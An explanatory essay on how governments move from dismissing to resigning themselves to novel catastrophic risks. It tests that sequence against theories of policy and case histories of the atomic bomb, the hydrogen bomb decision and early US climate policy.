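# How officials respond to catastrophic risks before those risks are widely accepted

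## The claimed sequence from dismissal to resignation, and how to test it

A *novel catastrophic risk* is a possible cause of very large harm that officials have no recent experience of and no settled procedure for handling. The atomic bomb was such a risk in 1939. Later examples include climate change, the loss of the ozone layer, new epidemic diseases and artificial intelligence. Usually a scientist or a specialist agency gives an *early warning*, which is a statement of the danger, backed by reasoning and evidence, that reaches officials before most people accept that the danger is real. Governments then have to decide what to do about something that has never happened, often relying on people they hardly know.

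According to a familiar complaint, officials begin with *dismissal*, the position that a risk is not real, not serious or too remote to need action. Some years later they move to *resignation*, the position that the risk is real but impossible or useless to prevent. The complaint holds that prevention was possible for a period in between, but nobody acted. If the complaint is right, better evidence does little good, because it only moves officials from one reason for inaction to another.

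### Why warnings come at a bad time

Part of the difficulty comes from timing rather than the character of officials. A warning arrives when the evidence is thin and action is easy, and by the time the evidence is good, action has become hard. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, wrote the standard statement of this problem in 1980, and later writers call it the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes a passage from his book saying that a technology can be controlled in its early stages, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. The passage adds that once the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

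*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that technologies become so hard to control later because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around them, and those with an interest in keeping them then obstruct any change. Other dangers also become harder to prevent over time, but for different reasons. An epidemic multiplies, and an asteroid needs a harder push the later it is deflected. The dilemma therefore extends well beyond technology.

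Collingridge's dilemma could also lead an honest official who weighed only evidence and cost to dismiss a risk early, when evidence is thin, and despair of it late, when control is costly and slow. That would produce the whole claimed sequence without laziness or deceit. But costly and slow control is still possible, and Collingridge himself did not despair. Genus and Stirling, who complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his arguments, list his remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that can be corrected later (which he called corrigibility), and drawing on similar decisions when knowledge about the technology is missing. On this view, thin evidence favors taking cheap, reversible steps over waiting.

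### Four accounts of the stages

The best-known version of the sequence is a joke from a 1986 episode of *Yes, Prime Minister*, a BBC comedy by Antony Jay and Jonathan Lynn. Two senior civil servants explain that the Foreign Office responds to any crisis in four stages. In the first, it says that nothing will happen. In the second, it says that something might happen but advises against doing anything. In the third, it says that action is desirable but impossible, and in the fourth, that action was possible but it is now too late.

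The joke is funny because officials keep changing their reasons but always end up doing nothing. It is also a prediction that officials will give those reasons in that order and never act. Officials refuse to act at stage two and say they can't act at stage three, so the two stages need different answers. The only evidence behind the joke is the writers' familiarity with how Whitehall officials talk. Audiences recognise the pattern, but that is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

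The American economist Anthony Downs gave a more serious account, though it describes the public rather than officials. Downs (1972) held that attention to a domestic problem passes through five stages, "almost always" in the same order. Before the public notices the problem, some experts may already be alarmed, and conditions are usually far worse than they will be later. Dramatic events then alarm the public and prompt a burst of enthusiasm for a solution. People find out what the solution would cost, their interest declines, and a long aftermath follows. Gupta (2015), in a chapter on Downs's article, quotes his description of the second half of the cycle as "increasing boredom with major issues".

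Political scientists call an event that sets off such a burst of attention a *focusing event*. Writers on AI tend to use *warning shot* for a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that they expect to move officials to act. If Downs is right, the best chance for prevention begins with such an event and shrinks when the costs become clear, largely regardless of what officials believe about the risk.

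*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) pointed out that Downs worked from his impression of the environmental issue and measured nothing. Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, coding each as the creation, replacement or abolition of an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which contained 67 per cent of all the changes for the environment but only 29 per cent for natural resources. In eleven of the twelve areas they could compare with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the decade after.

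Activity declined after the peak but did not return to its old level. In a group of areas that included defence and welfare, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. Decades are a coarse measure, and creating an office is not the same as preventing a disaster. But this part of the result is the most relevant to the complaint, because it counts against the idea that public alarm passes and leaves nothing behind. Once an agency exists, it has staff, a budget and a reason to keep attention on the subject.

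*The Rhetoric of Reaction*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1991), sorts the standard objections to reform into three theses but doesn't arrange them in a sequence. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the condition it is meant to remedy, the jeopardy thesis that it will endanger an earlier achievement, and the futility thesis that it will fail to "make a dent". Resignation is the futility thesis applied to a danger. If Hirschman is right, we should expect to hear it whenever somebody proposes action, as readily in the first year as in the twentieth.

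Hirschman's evidence is historical argument, and it supports the claim that opponents of reform keep using the same few objections. It does not settle whether an objection was false in a given case. According to the New York Review of Books, he judged the objections "often wrong", which implies that they were sometimes right. Some of his closing advice was also for people who sound alarms. He wrote that both sides should assess the dangers of action and of inaction, and remember that the worst is not always sure to happen.

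The scholarly work closest to the joke is the sociologist Stanley Cohen's work on how people and governments respond to news of atrocities. In *States of Denial*, Cohen (2001) distinguished three forms of denial. In literal denial, people say that nothing happened. In interpretive denial, they accept the fact but give it another meaning, for example by calling a forced expulsion a transfer of population. In implicatory denial, they accept both the fact and its usual meaning but reject what follows from them, above all any duty to act. Applied to a future danger, the three forms would be "there is no such danger", "there is something, but it is a minor fault", and "the danger is real, and there is nothing for us to do".

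Cohen did not claim that governments move through his categories in order, but he describes one case that looks like that sequence. In 1990 he began work on a report about the torture of Palestinian detainees in Israel. The official and mainstream response began with outright denial, then moved to attacks on the organisation behind the report, and then to renaming and justifying the abuse. A tone of acceptance followed, in which abuses were seen as intrinsic to the situation and there was "nothing to be done" before a political solution. An article in The Conversation, *How to get away with torture, insurrection, you name it*, describes politicians making a similar shift when faced with evidence, from calling an allegation untrue to playing it down or justifying the conduct.

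Cohen's own material on perpetrators is evidence against a fixed order. In a review of the book, Hamm (2002) highlights what he calls its principle of simultaneity, citing the Argentine junta of the late 1970s, which denied its campaign of terror and justified it at the same time. A government that can hold both positions at once need not move from one to the other. Cohen's evidence is rich (human rights reports, press coverage, and interviews with some fifty aid and human rights staff and twenty journalists), but it concerns cruelty that people had already committed, where officials often had something to hide. An official who doubts a forecast is in a different position and may be right. Cohen himself writes that some denials are true statements made in good faith, and that "nothing you can do" is sometimes a plain description of the facts.

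### Resignation, refusal and the race argument

That last concession is a problem for anyone who wants to accuse officials of resignation, because it resembles two other positions that deserve different treatment.

Governments routinely decide to accept risks they could reduce. They could cut road deaths sharply with a speed limit of 20 miles an hour everywhere, but they decline to. An official who says "we could prevent this, and we will not, because we would have to give up too much" may be making a bad choice, but voters can see the choice and argue with it. They can't do that when the official says "we cannot", because no choice is presented. This is why the World Health Organization's complaint had force in March 2020, when its head spoke of countries that "have decided there is nothing they can do" about Covid-19 (Rev, 2020). Six days later, he put the question as "whether they will"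 (WHO, 2020).

A correct judgment that prevention is not feasible can also be mistaken for resignation. No government can stop a large volcano from erupting. An official who says so uses the same words as one who has given up too early, and only evidence about what was feasible at the time can distinguish the two. It also matters exactly what the official calls impossible, because a government that cannot stop an eruption can still prevent some of the harm by moving people off the slopes.

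Officials can resign themselves to a risk because of the physics, the cost, or the public's supposed refusal to cooperate. Another common reason, influential in debates over weapons and AI, is the *race argument*: restraint is pointless because a rival will go ahead anyway. This argument depends on a prediction about the rival, which officials usually make with poor information, and on the assumption that nothing they do will change the rival's course.

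The strength of the race argument depends on what each government wants. If each prefers to go ahead whatever the other does, a promise of restraint will not hold, and only an agreement with inspection and penalties could change the outcome. If each would hold back once it was sure of the other, the argument rests only on mistrust, and a reliable way of checking might be enough to remove it. In both cases, restraint by one side alone may achieve little, but that does not make joint restraint impossible. Governments also often present a refusal as an inability, so one that says it cannot stop may mean that it would rather run the risk than come second.

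### Three dates and a quotation

None of the four accounts shows that the claimed sequence is common. Researchers can check whether it happened in a particular case by using the record to answer a fixed set of questions.

1. When did the first credible early warning reach officials, when did the *acknowledgment* come (the first official statement that the risk is real and serious), and when did the first binding *preventive measure* follow? A preventive measure is a binding rule, a funded programme or an agreement that reduces the chance or the size of the harm. Speeches and advisory committees do not qualify.
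2. What did officials actually claim, in their own words?
3. Did the claim amount to "cannot" or to "will not"?
4. Did later events bear it out?

The *delay* is the time from the warning to the first binding measure. All three dates require judgment, especially the date of the warning, because hindsight makes it easy to pick out the one letter in the files that turned out to be right. A warning should count as credible only if it gave reasons that a competent reader could have checked when it arrived. The date of the first binding measure can also mislead, because the delay ends on that date even if the measure is weak.

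Quotations also need care, because officials sometimes offer *reassurance*, statements meant to calm the public whatever the officials believe in private. An official who gave a reassuring speech may have expressed worry in a memorandum. Internal papers, where they survive, are better evidence of what officials thought.

In an invented case, the geological survey of a small mountain country tells the interior ministry in 2001 that a lake has formed behind a weakening wall of ice and rubble, and that a flood would reach a valley of 40,000 people. Siphons could lower the lake for $5 million. In 2002 the minister tells parliament that the lake has never hurt anyone and never will. By 2009 the lake has tripled in size, and a new minister concedes that the danger is real but says no government could prevent a flood. In 2011 a neighbouring country drains a similar lake with siphons and a tunnel.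 In 2013 parliament votes $60 million for the same works, and the engineers finish before the wall gives way.

The warning came in 2001, the acknowledgment eight years later in 2009, and the binding measure four years after that in 2013, for a total delay of twelve years. The claim in 2009 was that the country could not prevent the flood, and the neighbour's success suggests that this was wrong. The country went through dismissal and resignation in the expected order, but it still prevented the flood, although it acted late and paid twelve times the price.

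The verdict depends on the details of the case. If the minister had said in 2009 that the country could drain the lake but preferred to spend the money on hospitals, that would have been a choice to accept the risk. If engineers had found that any work on the enlarged lake would bring down the wall, "cannot" would have been correct about preventing the flood, though the ministry could still have moved the villages. But siphons would have worked in 2002. A "cannot" may be true when an official says it only because of an earlier dismissal. Anyone testing the sequence therefore has to check whether action was feasible at the date of the warning as well as at the date of the claim.

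Three kinds of finding would count against the claimed sequence. Officials may act early, adopting a binding measure soon after the warning and before the danger is widely known. They may acknowledge a risk late but still prevent the harm, as in the mountain country. Or they may turn out to have been right to dismiss the risk. A single clear case of early action is enough to refute the strict version of the complaint, that officials always waste the chance to prevent harm. The looser version, that they usually waste it, is much harder to settle, because a handful of well-known cases cannot show how often this happens.

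Dismissals that proved right are the hardest of these cases to collect. A *missed warning*, an early warning that proved right but that nobody acted on in time, leaves a disaster and an inquiry behind it. A *false alarm*, an early warning that officials acted on but that proved wrong, leaves a bill and embarrassed officials. The label "false alarm" needs caution, because a measure that works removes the evidence that it was needed. When officials dismiss a warning and nothing happens, there is no inquiry or bill, and hardly anyone writes the history. Studies of missed warnings mostly start from disasters, so they almost inevitably leave these cases out, as does the joke.

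## The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, 1939 to 1950

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938, and within weeks physicists in several countries realized that this might make a bomb possible. A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, and so on, the result is a chain reaction.

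Governments received two warnings about the discovery of nuclear fission. The first was that Nazi Germany might build a bomb first. American officials neglected that warning for about two years, then responded by building the bomb themselves. The second warning, that an arms race would follow once the weapon existed, reached heads of government later and had much less effect.

### Two years of small grants

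The first approach to the American government came in March 1939, when George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia University, arranged by telephone for Enrico Fermi to brief the Navy. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official history, published in 1945, the Navy expressed interest, asked for further news and did nothing else.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, then enlisted Albert Einstein. In a letter dated 2 August 1939, Einstein told President Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, presented the letter on 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about funding, but changed his mind over breakfast the next day. In *President Roosevelt's response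 to Dr. Einstein* (1939), Roosevelt called the information "of such import" that he had convened a board to investigate it.

This board, the Uranium Committee, told Roosevelt on 1 November that a bomb was a possibility. In February 1940 its chairman, Lyman Briggs, reported its first funding, $6,000 from the Army and Navy. Nine months later the scientists had spent only about $3,200 of that, on graphite and cadmium.

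The officials had some excuse, because nobody could have justified a crash programme on the early evidence. Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, described a pile of about 100 tons of graphite containing 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide, but conceded that nobody could forecast the outcome "with any degree of assurance". In his letter, Einstein described a bomb that might be too heavy for an aircraft and would have to arrive by ship. But the measurements that would have improved the evidence were cheap. In June 1940 the committee's advisers estimated that the next experiments would cost about $140,000, and the first contract, for $40,000, came only in November.

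### The estimate that changed minds

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element whose nuclei differ in weight. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting, and 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits readily. In a block of natural uranium, the uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to continue. Mixing in a light material such as water or graphite slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium-235. But a reaction that runs on slow neutrons makes a poor bomb, because the uranium heats up, bursts its container and flies apart before much of it has split. The energy released is about what ordinary explosives would give.

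In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, considered how a chain reaction would work in nearly pure uranium-235. They argued in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) that almost every collision would cause a fission, even with fast neutrons, so the neutrons would not need to be slowed down. A fast neutron would travel about 2.6 centimetres before it hit a nucleus. In a small sphere, too many neutrons would escape through the surface, but above a critical radius the reaction would sustain itself. Frisch and Peierls estimated that radius at 2.1 centimetres, which gave a mass of 600 grams. The neutrons would multiply roughly every four billionths of a second, compared with a ten-thousandth of a second or longer in a reaction that used slowed neutrons, so a large part of the energy would be released before the metal flew apart.

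A bomb now seemed to need about a pound of uranium-235, rather than tons of material. The obstacle was now the industrial problem of separating enough of it. Frisch and Peierls guessed that 100,000 separating tubes would yield 100 grams a day.

Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235, which is roughly 50 kilograms for a bare sphere. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds their estimate far too low but their analysis fundamentally sound. They had named the critical size as the one uncertainty and proposed experiments to settle it. That openness makes the memorandum a good example of a credible early warning.

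They also wrote that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use, and that no shelter would protect a population from it. They thought the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one, so they proposed starting production at once, even if Britain never meant to attack with it.

### From the MAUD report to the full programme

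The British government gave the question to a panel of scientists, the MAUD Committee, whose members said they began with "more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 they had concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. The MAUD Committee (1941) put the cost of a separation plant at about £5 million and thought that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Its members added that the effort would not be wasted even if the war with Germany ended first, since no country would risk being without such a weapon.

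American officials were slow to respond. When the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant visited in the summer of 1941, he learned that the British reports were in a safe and that nobody had acted on them. *The indiscretion of Mark Oliphant* (2018) describes how he then went to the University of California to press the case himself. Meanwhile, a National Academy of Sciences review committee under Arthur Compton had reported twice, without much conviction about a bomb. Even so, Compton insisted in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the country "must not risk" letting an enemy use fission first.

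Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, received a draft of the MAUD report in July 1941, just after the Academy's second review had disappointed him. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence to its plans and to the respect its scientists had in Washington. Bush's deputy, James Conant, had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war, but he changed his mind that September. The Nuclear Museum (2014) quotes him as saying, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

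In October Roosevelt agreed to expand the work. The third Academy review, dated 6 November, was the first to take a uranium-235 bomb as its main subject (National Academy of Sciences 1941). It was more cautious than the British report but supported going ahead. The reviewers had not seen the British report, so the two counted as independent assessments. On 6 December 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor, Conant announced what Smyth calls an "all out" effort. Until then the sixteen approved projects had totaled about $300,000, while the main radar laboratory had a budget of several million.

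Officials acknowledged the risk in October 1941 and funded a programme in December, 21 months after the Frisch-Peierls memorandum of March 1940, if that counts as the first credible warning. The delay is five months longer if counted from Roosevelt's receipt of Einstein's letter. "Preventive measure" is an awkward term for the programme, but it is fair in one respect, because Frisch and Peierls had proposed a counter-threat as the only defence.

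The physicists had been right that a bomb could be built but wrong about Germany, which was not close to having one. American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 that made Germany's lack of progress fairly clear, but the American programme continued. Einstein later regretted his letter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock* quotes him as saying that, had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger."

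### The warning about an arms race

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and urged that Britain and America tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready. He thought that telling the Soviets while the three countries were still allies might lead to an agreement on control, but that waiting until the bomb had been used would make the approach look like a threat. The meeting went badly. Roosevelt gave Bohr a friendlier hearing in August, but in September he and Churchill rejected the idea in writing and agreed to look into Bohr's activities in case he leaked secrets to the Russians. Soviet intelligence already knew about the project, and according to the Department of Energy, British discussions of the MAUD report had probably alerted it.

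In June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned the War Department that neither secrecy nor control of uranium supplies would prevent a nuclear arms race, and that other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, arguing that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any international agreement on nuclear weapons. The government's scientific advisers replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

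Unlike the warning about Germany, Bohr's warning did not need a technical result before officials acknowledged it. In November 1945, eighteen months after Bohr saw Churchill, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. For a while, this declaration led to some progress.

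In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. They doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, because the same plants can make reactor fuel or explosive. Under their scheme, any such plant in national hands would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

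The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added penalties that no great power could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The Americans were unwilling to give up their monopoly in exchange for a promise, and the Soviet government would not open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. By the end of 1946 the talks were deadlocked. The two governments accepted no binding limit on testing or building the weapons until the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, nineteen years after Bohr's warning.

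### The decision on the "Super"

The Soviet test of 1949 revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, which physicists had discussed since the war and called the Super. In this design, a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium is cheap and has no critical mass, so a designer could make the explosion larger just by adding more.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Eight of the nine members, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed the Super without dissent, although its members gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. They still supported other nuclear weapons,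 and in the same report they asked for more fissionable material and more bombs for battlefield use.

Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the hydrogen bomb "should never be produced". They argued that a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs could only be a means of killing civilians and might become a weapon of genocide. If the Soviet Union built one, they thought the American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. Two other members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but made their position conditional. They wanted the President to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

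Later accounts sometimes describe this as advice against only a crash programme. Oppenheimer had trouble on this point at his 1954 security hearing. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces an exchange in which counsel asked whether the majority's statement opposed only a crash programme, and he answered, "No. It opposed the program."

The five commissioners disagreed in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), which went to Truman on 9 November. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, who wrote the 1945 history, advised against development at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and, if that failed, to develop the bomb. But all five agreed that two such programmes would intensify the arms race, that about ten of the bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and that the Russians could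 probably build one as fast as the Americans.

The case for the Super came mainly from Congress and the military. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word letter, which Hewlett and Duncan summarise in *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history. McMahon saw "no moral dividing line" between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage, and he thought catastrophe was all but certain if Russia got the weapon first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff held that a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable" and that the Super might deter war, though they did not think a crash programme necessary. Strauss could not see how the scientists could favour bigger and more efficient fission bombs but reject the Super, a sharper objection that they never fully answered.

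The case for the hydrogen bomb was weak on military value. Paul Fine of the AEC's staff calculated that, unless hydrogen bombs were very large, they would devastate hardly more area than the fission bombs that the same materials and plants could produce. John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, pressed the Defense Department for its own estimate of the weapon's military value. Hewlett and Duncan report that the military avoided giving one and repeated its general conclusions.

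On 31 January 1950 Acheson, by then Secretary of State, went to the White House with Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, for a meeting that lasted less than ten minutes. In a well-known version, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said that there was then no choice. Hewlett and Duncan's account does not include the question, but it reports similar reasoning. Truman said that the United States should never use such weapons but that Russian behaviour left him no choice but to make them. When Lilienthal began to object, Truman added that a senator had revealed the secret on television, and that there was now so much excitement that he had no choice but to go ahead.

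### Testing the race argument

Truman's decision is a clear case of the race argument, and writers on AI policy still dispute its lessons. The prediction about the rival was correct this time. Soviet physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb for several years, and both governments made the work a high priority in late 1949 and early 1950. The United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true two-stage weapon in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued its own work.

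That is strong evidence that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet programme, but it does not show that America had to match it. The advisory committee had allowed for a Soviet Super and argued that ordinary atomic bombs would deter its use. Later events give that argument some support. In November 1952 the United States also tested a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

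The officials knew enough to propose a better form of joint restraint than the one they debated. The advisory committee had said that nobody could be sure of a design without exploding it. The AEC believed that it could detect a first Soviet explosion, and Fermi and Rabi thought so too. A ban on testing would therefore have been largely self-policing, with no need for the inspectors over whom the Baruch talks had failed. The historians' case that the two countries could have avoided or delayed the weapon rests mainly on this argument.

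Nobody put such an offer to Moscow, so the government never checked its claim that nothing could influence the Soviet Union. The claim may have been true. Sakharov's testimony suggests that Stalin would have refused the offer or cheated, and a country could have honoured a ban while preparing everything short of a test. But the United States would have lost little by asking. As Smyth pointed out in November 1949, a decision not to proceed was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The design then being considered never worked, and the Americans did not find one that did until early 1951, though the programme Truman ordered probably helped them find it. In 1952 Vannevar Bush tried to have the first test postponed to leave time for such an offer, and he later testified that the test had ended the chance of an agreement to stop testing.

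The warning came on 30 October 1949, and the AEC accepted the danger in secret ten days later, without first dismissing it. The first binding restraint was again the 1963 treaty, almost fourteen years after the warning. On 31 January 1950, Acheson said that pressure from Congress made it impossible to defer the decision, and Johnson agreed that they had to protect the President. Truman could have waited, though it would have hurt him politically, so "no choice" partly meant that he was unwilling to wait.

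### Between complacency and panic

As the arsenals grew, American officials also worried about how the public felt. *Between complacency and panic* (Henderson, 2020) traces to this period a lasting way of talking about risk, which warns against both too much fear and too little. Civil defence planners under President Eisenhower believed that hysterical citizens would be useless in an attack and that complacent ones would not prepare for it. In 1954, Eisenhower told the US Chamber of Commerce that Americans must neither exaggerate the danger nor become complacent.

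Many scientists held the same view. The psychologist Dwight Chapman wrote in 1953 that the public must be neither too paralysed nor too frenzied to do what was necessary. The oceanographer Roger Revelle thought existing knowledge about nuclear waste should dispel much of both the overconfidence and the fear.

This is sensible advice for a civil defence drill, but it is incomplete as a guide to policy because it addresses how worried people should be, not whether the government is doing enough. It also served as reassurance while, as Henderson notes, federal agencies were keeping secrets about the health effects of radioactivity. His evidence is a collection of quotations, so it shows how common this language was but not whether it delayed anything.

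In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar used the same language for a different purpose. He wrote that experts should encourage "sober, continued, active concern" rather than complacency or fear, and proposed measuring how much strontium-90 from nuclear tests was reaching people by collecting children's milk teeth, which take up the element as they form. Researchers in St Louis did so on a large scale, and their findings strengthened the campaign for the 1963 test ban.

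## Global warming, 1965 to 1992

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight reach the ground but absorbs some of the heat the ground gives off, which keeps the surface warmer. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air. Scientists had worked out the principle by the end of the nineteenth century. "Too late" is an imprecise phrase for the resulting warming, because a government that can no longer prevent all of it can still affect how much there is.

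In November 1965, President Johnson's science advisers published a report on pollution. In it, a panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle warned that by 2000 carbon dioxide from burning fuel might change the climate measurably, perhaps markedly, and that the change could harm people. The panel included its measurements and arithmetic, so other scientists could check them. The only remedy it discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, and it did not discuss burning less fuel.

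### Postponement, 1977 to 1980

In July 1977 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, sent Carter a memorandum on the possibility of catastrophic climate change. Press thought the evidence had turned a speculation into a serious hypothesis. He wanted a response that was neither complacent nor panicky. Eisenhower's officials had used much the same formula about the bomb. James Schlesinger, who ran Carter's energy policy, advised that the matter was still too uncertain for the President to take up.

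Carter's response to the oil crisis relied heavily on coal. In July 1979 he proposed an $88 billion plan to make liquid fuel from coal and from shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. These fuels release more carbon dioxide per unit of energy than ordinary oil. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald attacked the plan in the Washington Post. Senator Abraham Ribicoff noticed the article and asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance.

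The Academy turned to Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who arranged a short study at the end of a summer meeting. His group considered only how well anyone could estimate the effect of more carbon dioxide on the climate. *Carbon Dioxide and the Greenhouse Effect*, a 1986 law journal article by Einhorn and Charo, gives the group's estimate as 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, plus or minus 1.5°C. The group looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and found none, though it thought the oceans might delay the warming by several decades. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, still thought 3°C the most likely figure.

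Charney's group made no recommendation on policy. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) shows that this restraint was common. MacDonald himself had led a study for JASON, a group of scientists who usually advised on defence. The study found dramatic warming at the poles but concluded that it was not yet time for far-reaching action. In the spring of 1980 an Academy panel under the economist Thomas Schelling wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

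At this stage officials postponed the issue more than they dismissed it. In April 1980 Press reacted angrily to a draft report from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. He called it a disservice to alarm the public about hazards "so speculative and uncertain", although three years earlier he had privately told the President that they might be catastrophic. That same year the deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an article about the administration's plan to triple coal burning by 1995. She discussed acid rain and water quality but did not mention carbon dioxide.

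In June 1980 Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which set up a corporation to promote synthetic fuels. The same law ordered the Academy to make a full study of what carbon dioxide would do.

### The EPA's answer

Two official reports appeared in October 1983, the EPA's two days before the other. In the EPA report, *Can we delay a greenhouse warming?*, Seidel and Keyes (1983) examined whether limits on fossil fuels could delay the warming. They used a chain of models to project how much of each fuel the world would burn, how much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, and how far the temperature would rise. They then ran the models again with a tax or a ban in place and compared when the warming would occur.

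With no new policy, the EPA expected warming of 2°C by the middle of the twenty-first century and 5°C by 2100. Seidel and Keyes calculated how many years each policy would delay warming of 2°C, and Einhorn and Charo report the results.

| Policy | Delay in reaching 2°C |
|---|---|
| Tax on each fuel in proportion to its carbon dioxide | Too small to measure |
| Taxes twice as high, in every country | 5 years |
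| Ban on shale oil | Not significant |
| Ban on shale oil and synthetic fuels | 5 years |
| Ban on coal, phased in over twenty years | 15 years |
| Ban on coal and shale oil | 25 years |

The first tax was already severe, doubling the price of shale oil and adding 52 per cent to the price of coal, 41 per cent to conventional oil and 29 per cent to natural gas. Banning a single fuel would have only a weak effect because another would replace it. Producers would make synthetic oil from coal if governments banned only shale oil, while shale oil would fill much of the gap from the middle of the century if they banned only coal.

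Seidel and Keyes thought only the ban on both coal and shale oil would be effective, but they judged it economically and politically infeasible. They recommended more research on adapting to a warmer climate and on how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. Einhorn and Charo agreed that giving up coal was almost politically impossible, for three reasons. Coal-fired power stations then under construction might still be running in 2050. The United States, the Soviet Union and China held 82 per cent of the world's coal and would lose between $1 trillion and $2.5 trillion in revenue. An American ban alone would achieve too little, since the Soviet Union and China held 57 per cent of the coal.

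That last reason resembles the race argument, but it applies even without rivalry, as long as other countries keep burning coal. Rotty, an energy researcher at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had likewise called unilateral American action "of limited consequence", because other regions' emissions were large and growing. He still wanted planners to consider how American policy would influence other countries.

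The EPA's *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* was less final than the "not much" that many readers took as its answer. Seidel and Keyes wrote, in a passage Gizmodo quoted when it interviewed Seidel 36 years later, that a move away from fossil fuels might be more gradual and less expensive if governments adopted energy policies immediately rather than decades later. Seidel said in the interview that nobody at the time expected any of the policies to be used. He and Keyes modelled taxes and bans because those were the obvious options.

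### The Academy's answer

The Academy's report, *Changing Climate*, was nearly 500 pages long. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee that produced it. Specialists wrote the chapters separately, and a synthesis set out what all the committee members could endorse.

Most of the chapters put the danger further in the future than earlier estimates had. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe gave low, medium and high values to uncertain quantities such as population growth and the ease of replacing carbon fuels, and ran many combinations. In the average case, carbon dioxide doubled around 2070. The usual method, which assumed that fuel use would keep growing at its past rate of 4.3 per cent a year, had given 2035. Revelle expected the sea to rise by about 70 centimetres in a century, well below earlier estimates of 144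 to 217. A workshop he chaired thought it highly unlikely that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disappear in less than 200 years. Another chapter found no harm to American farming in the foreseeable future, except perhaps from a shortage of water for irrigation.

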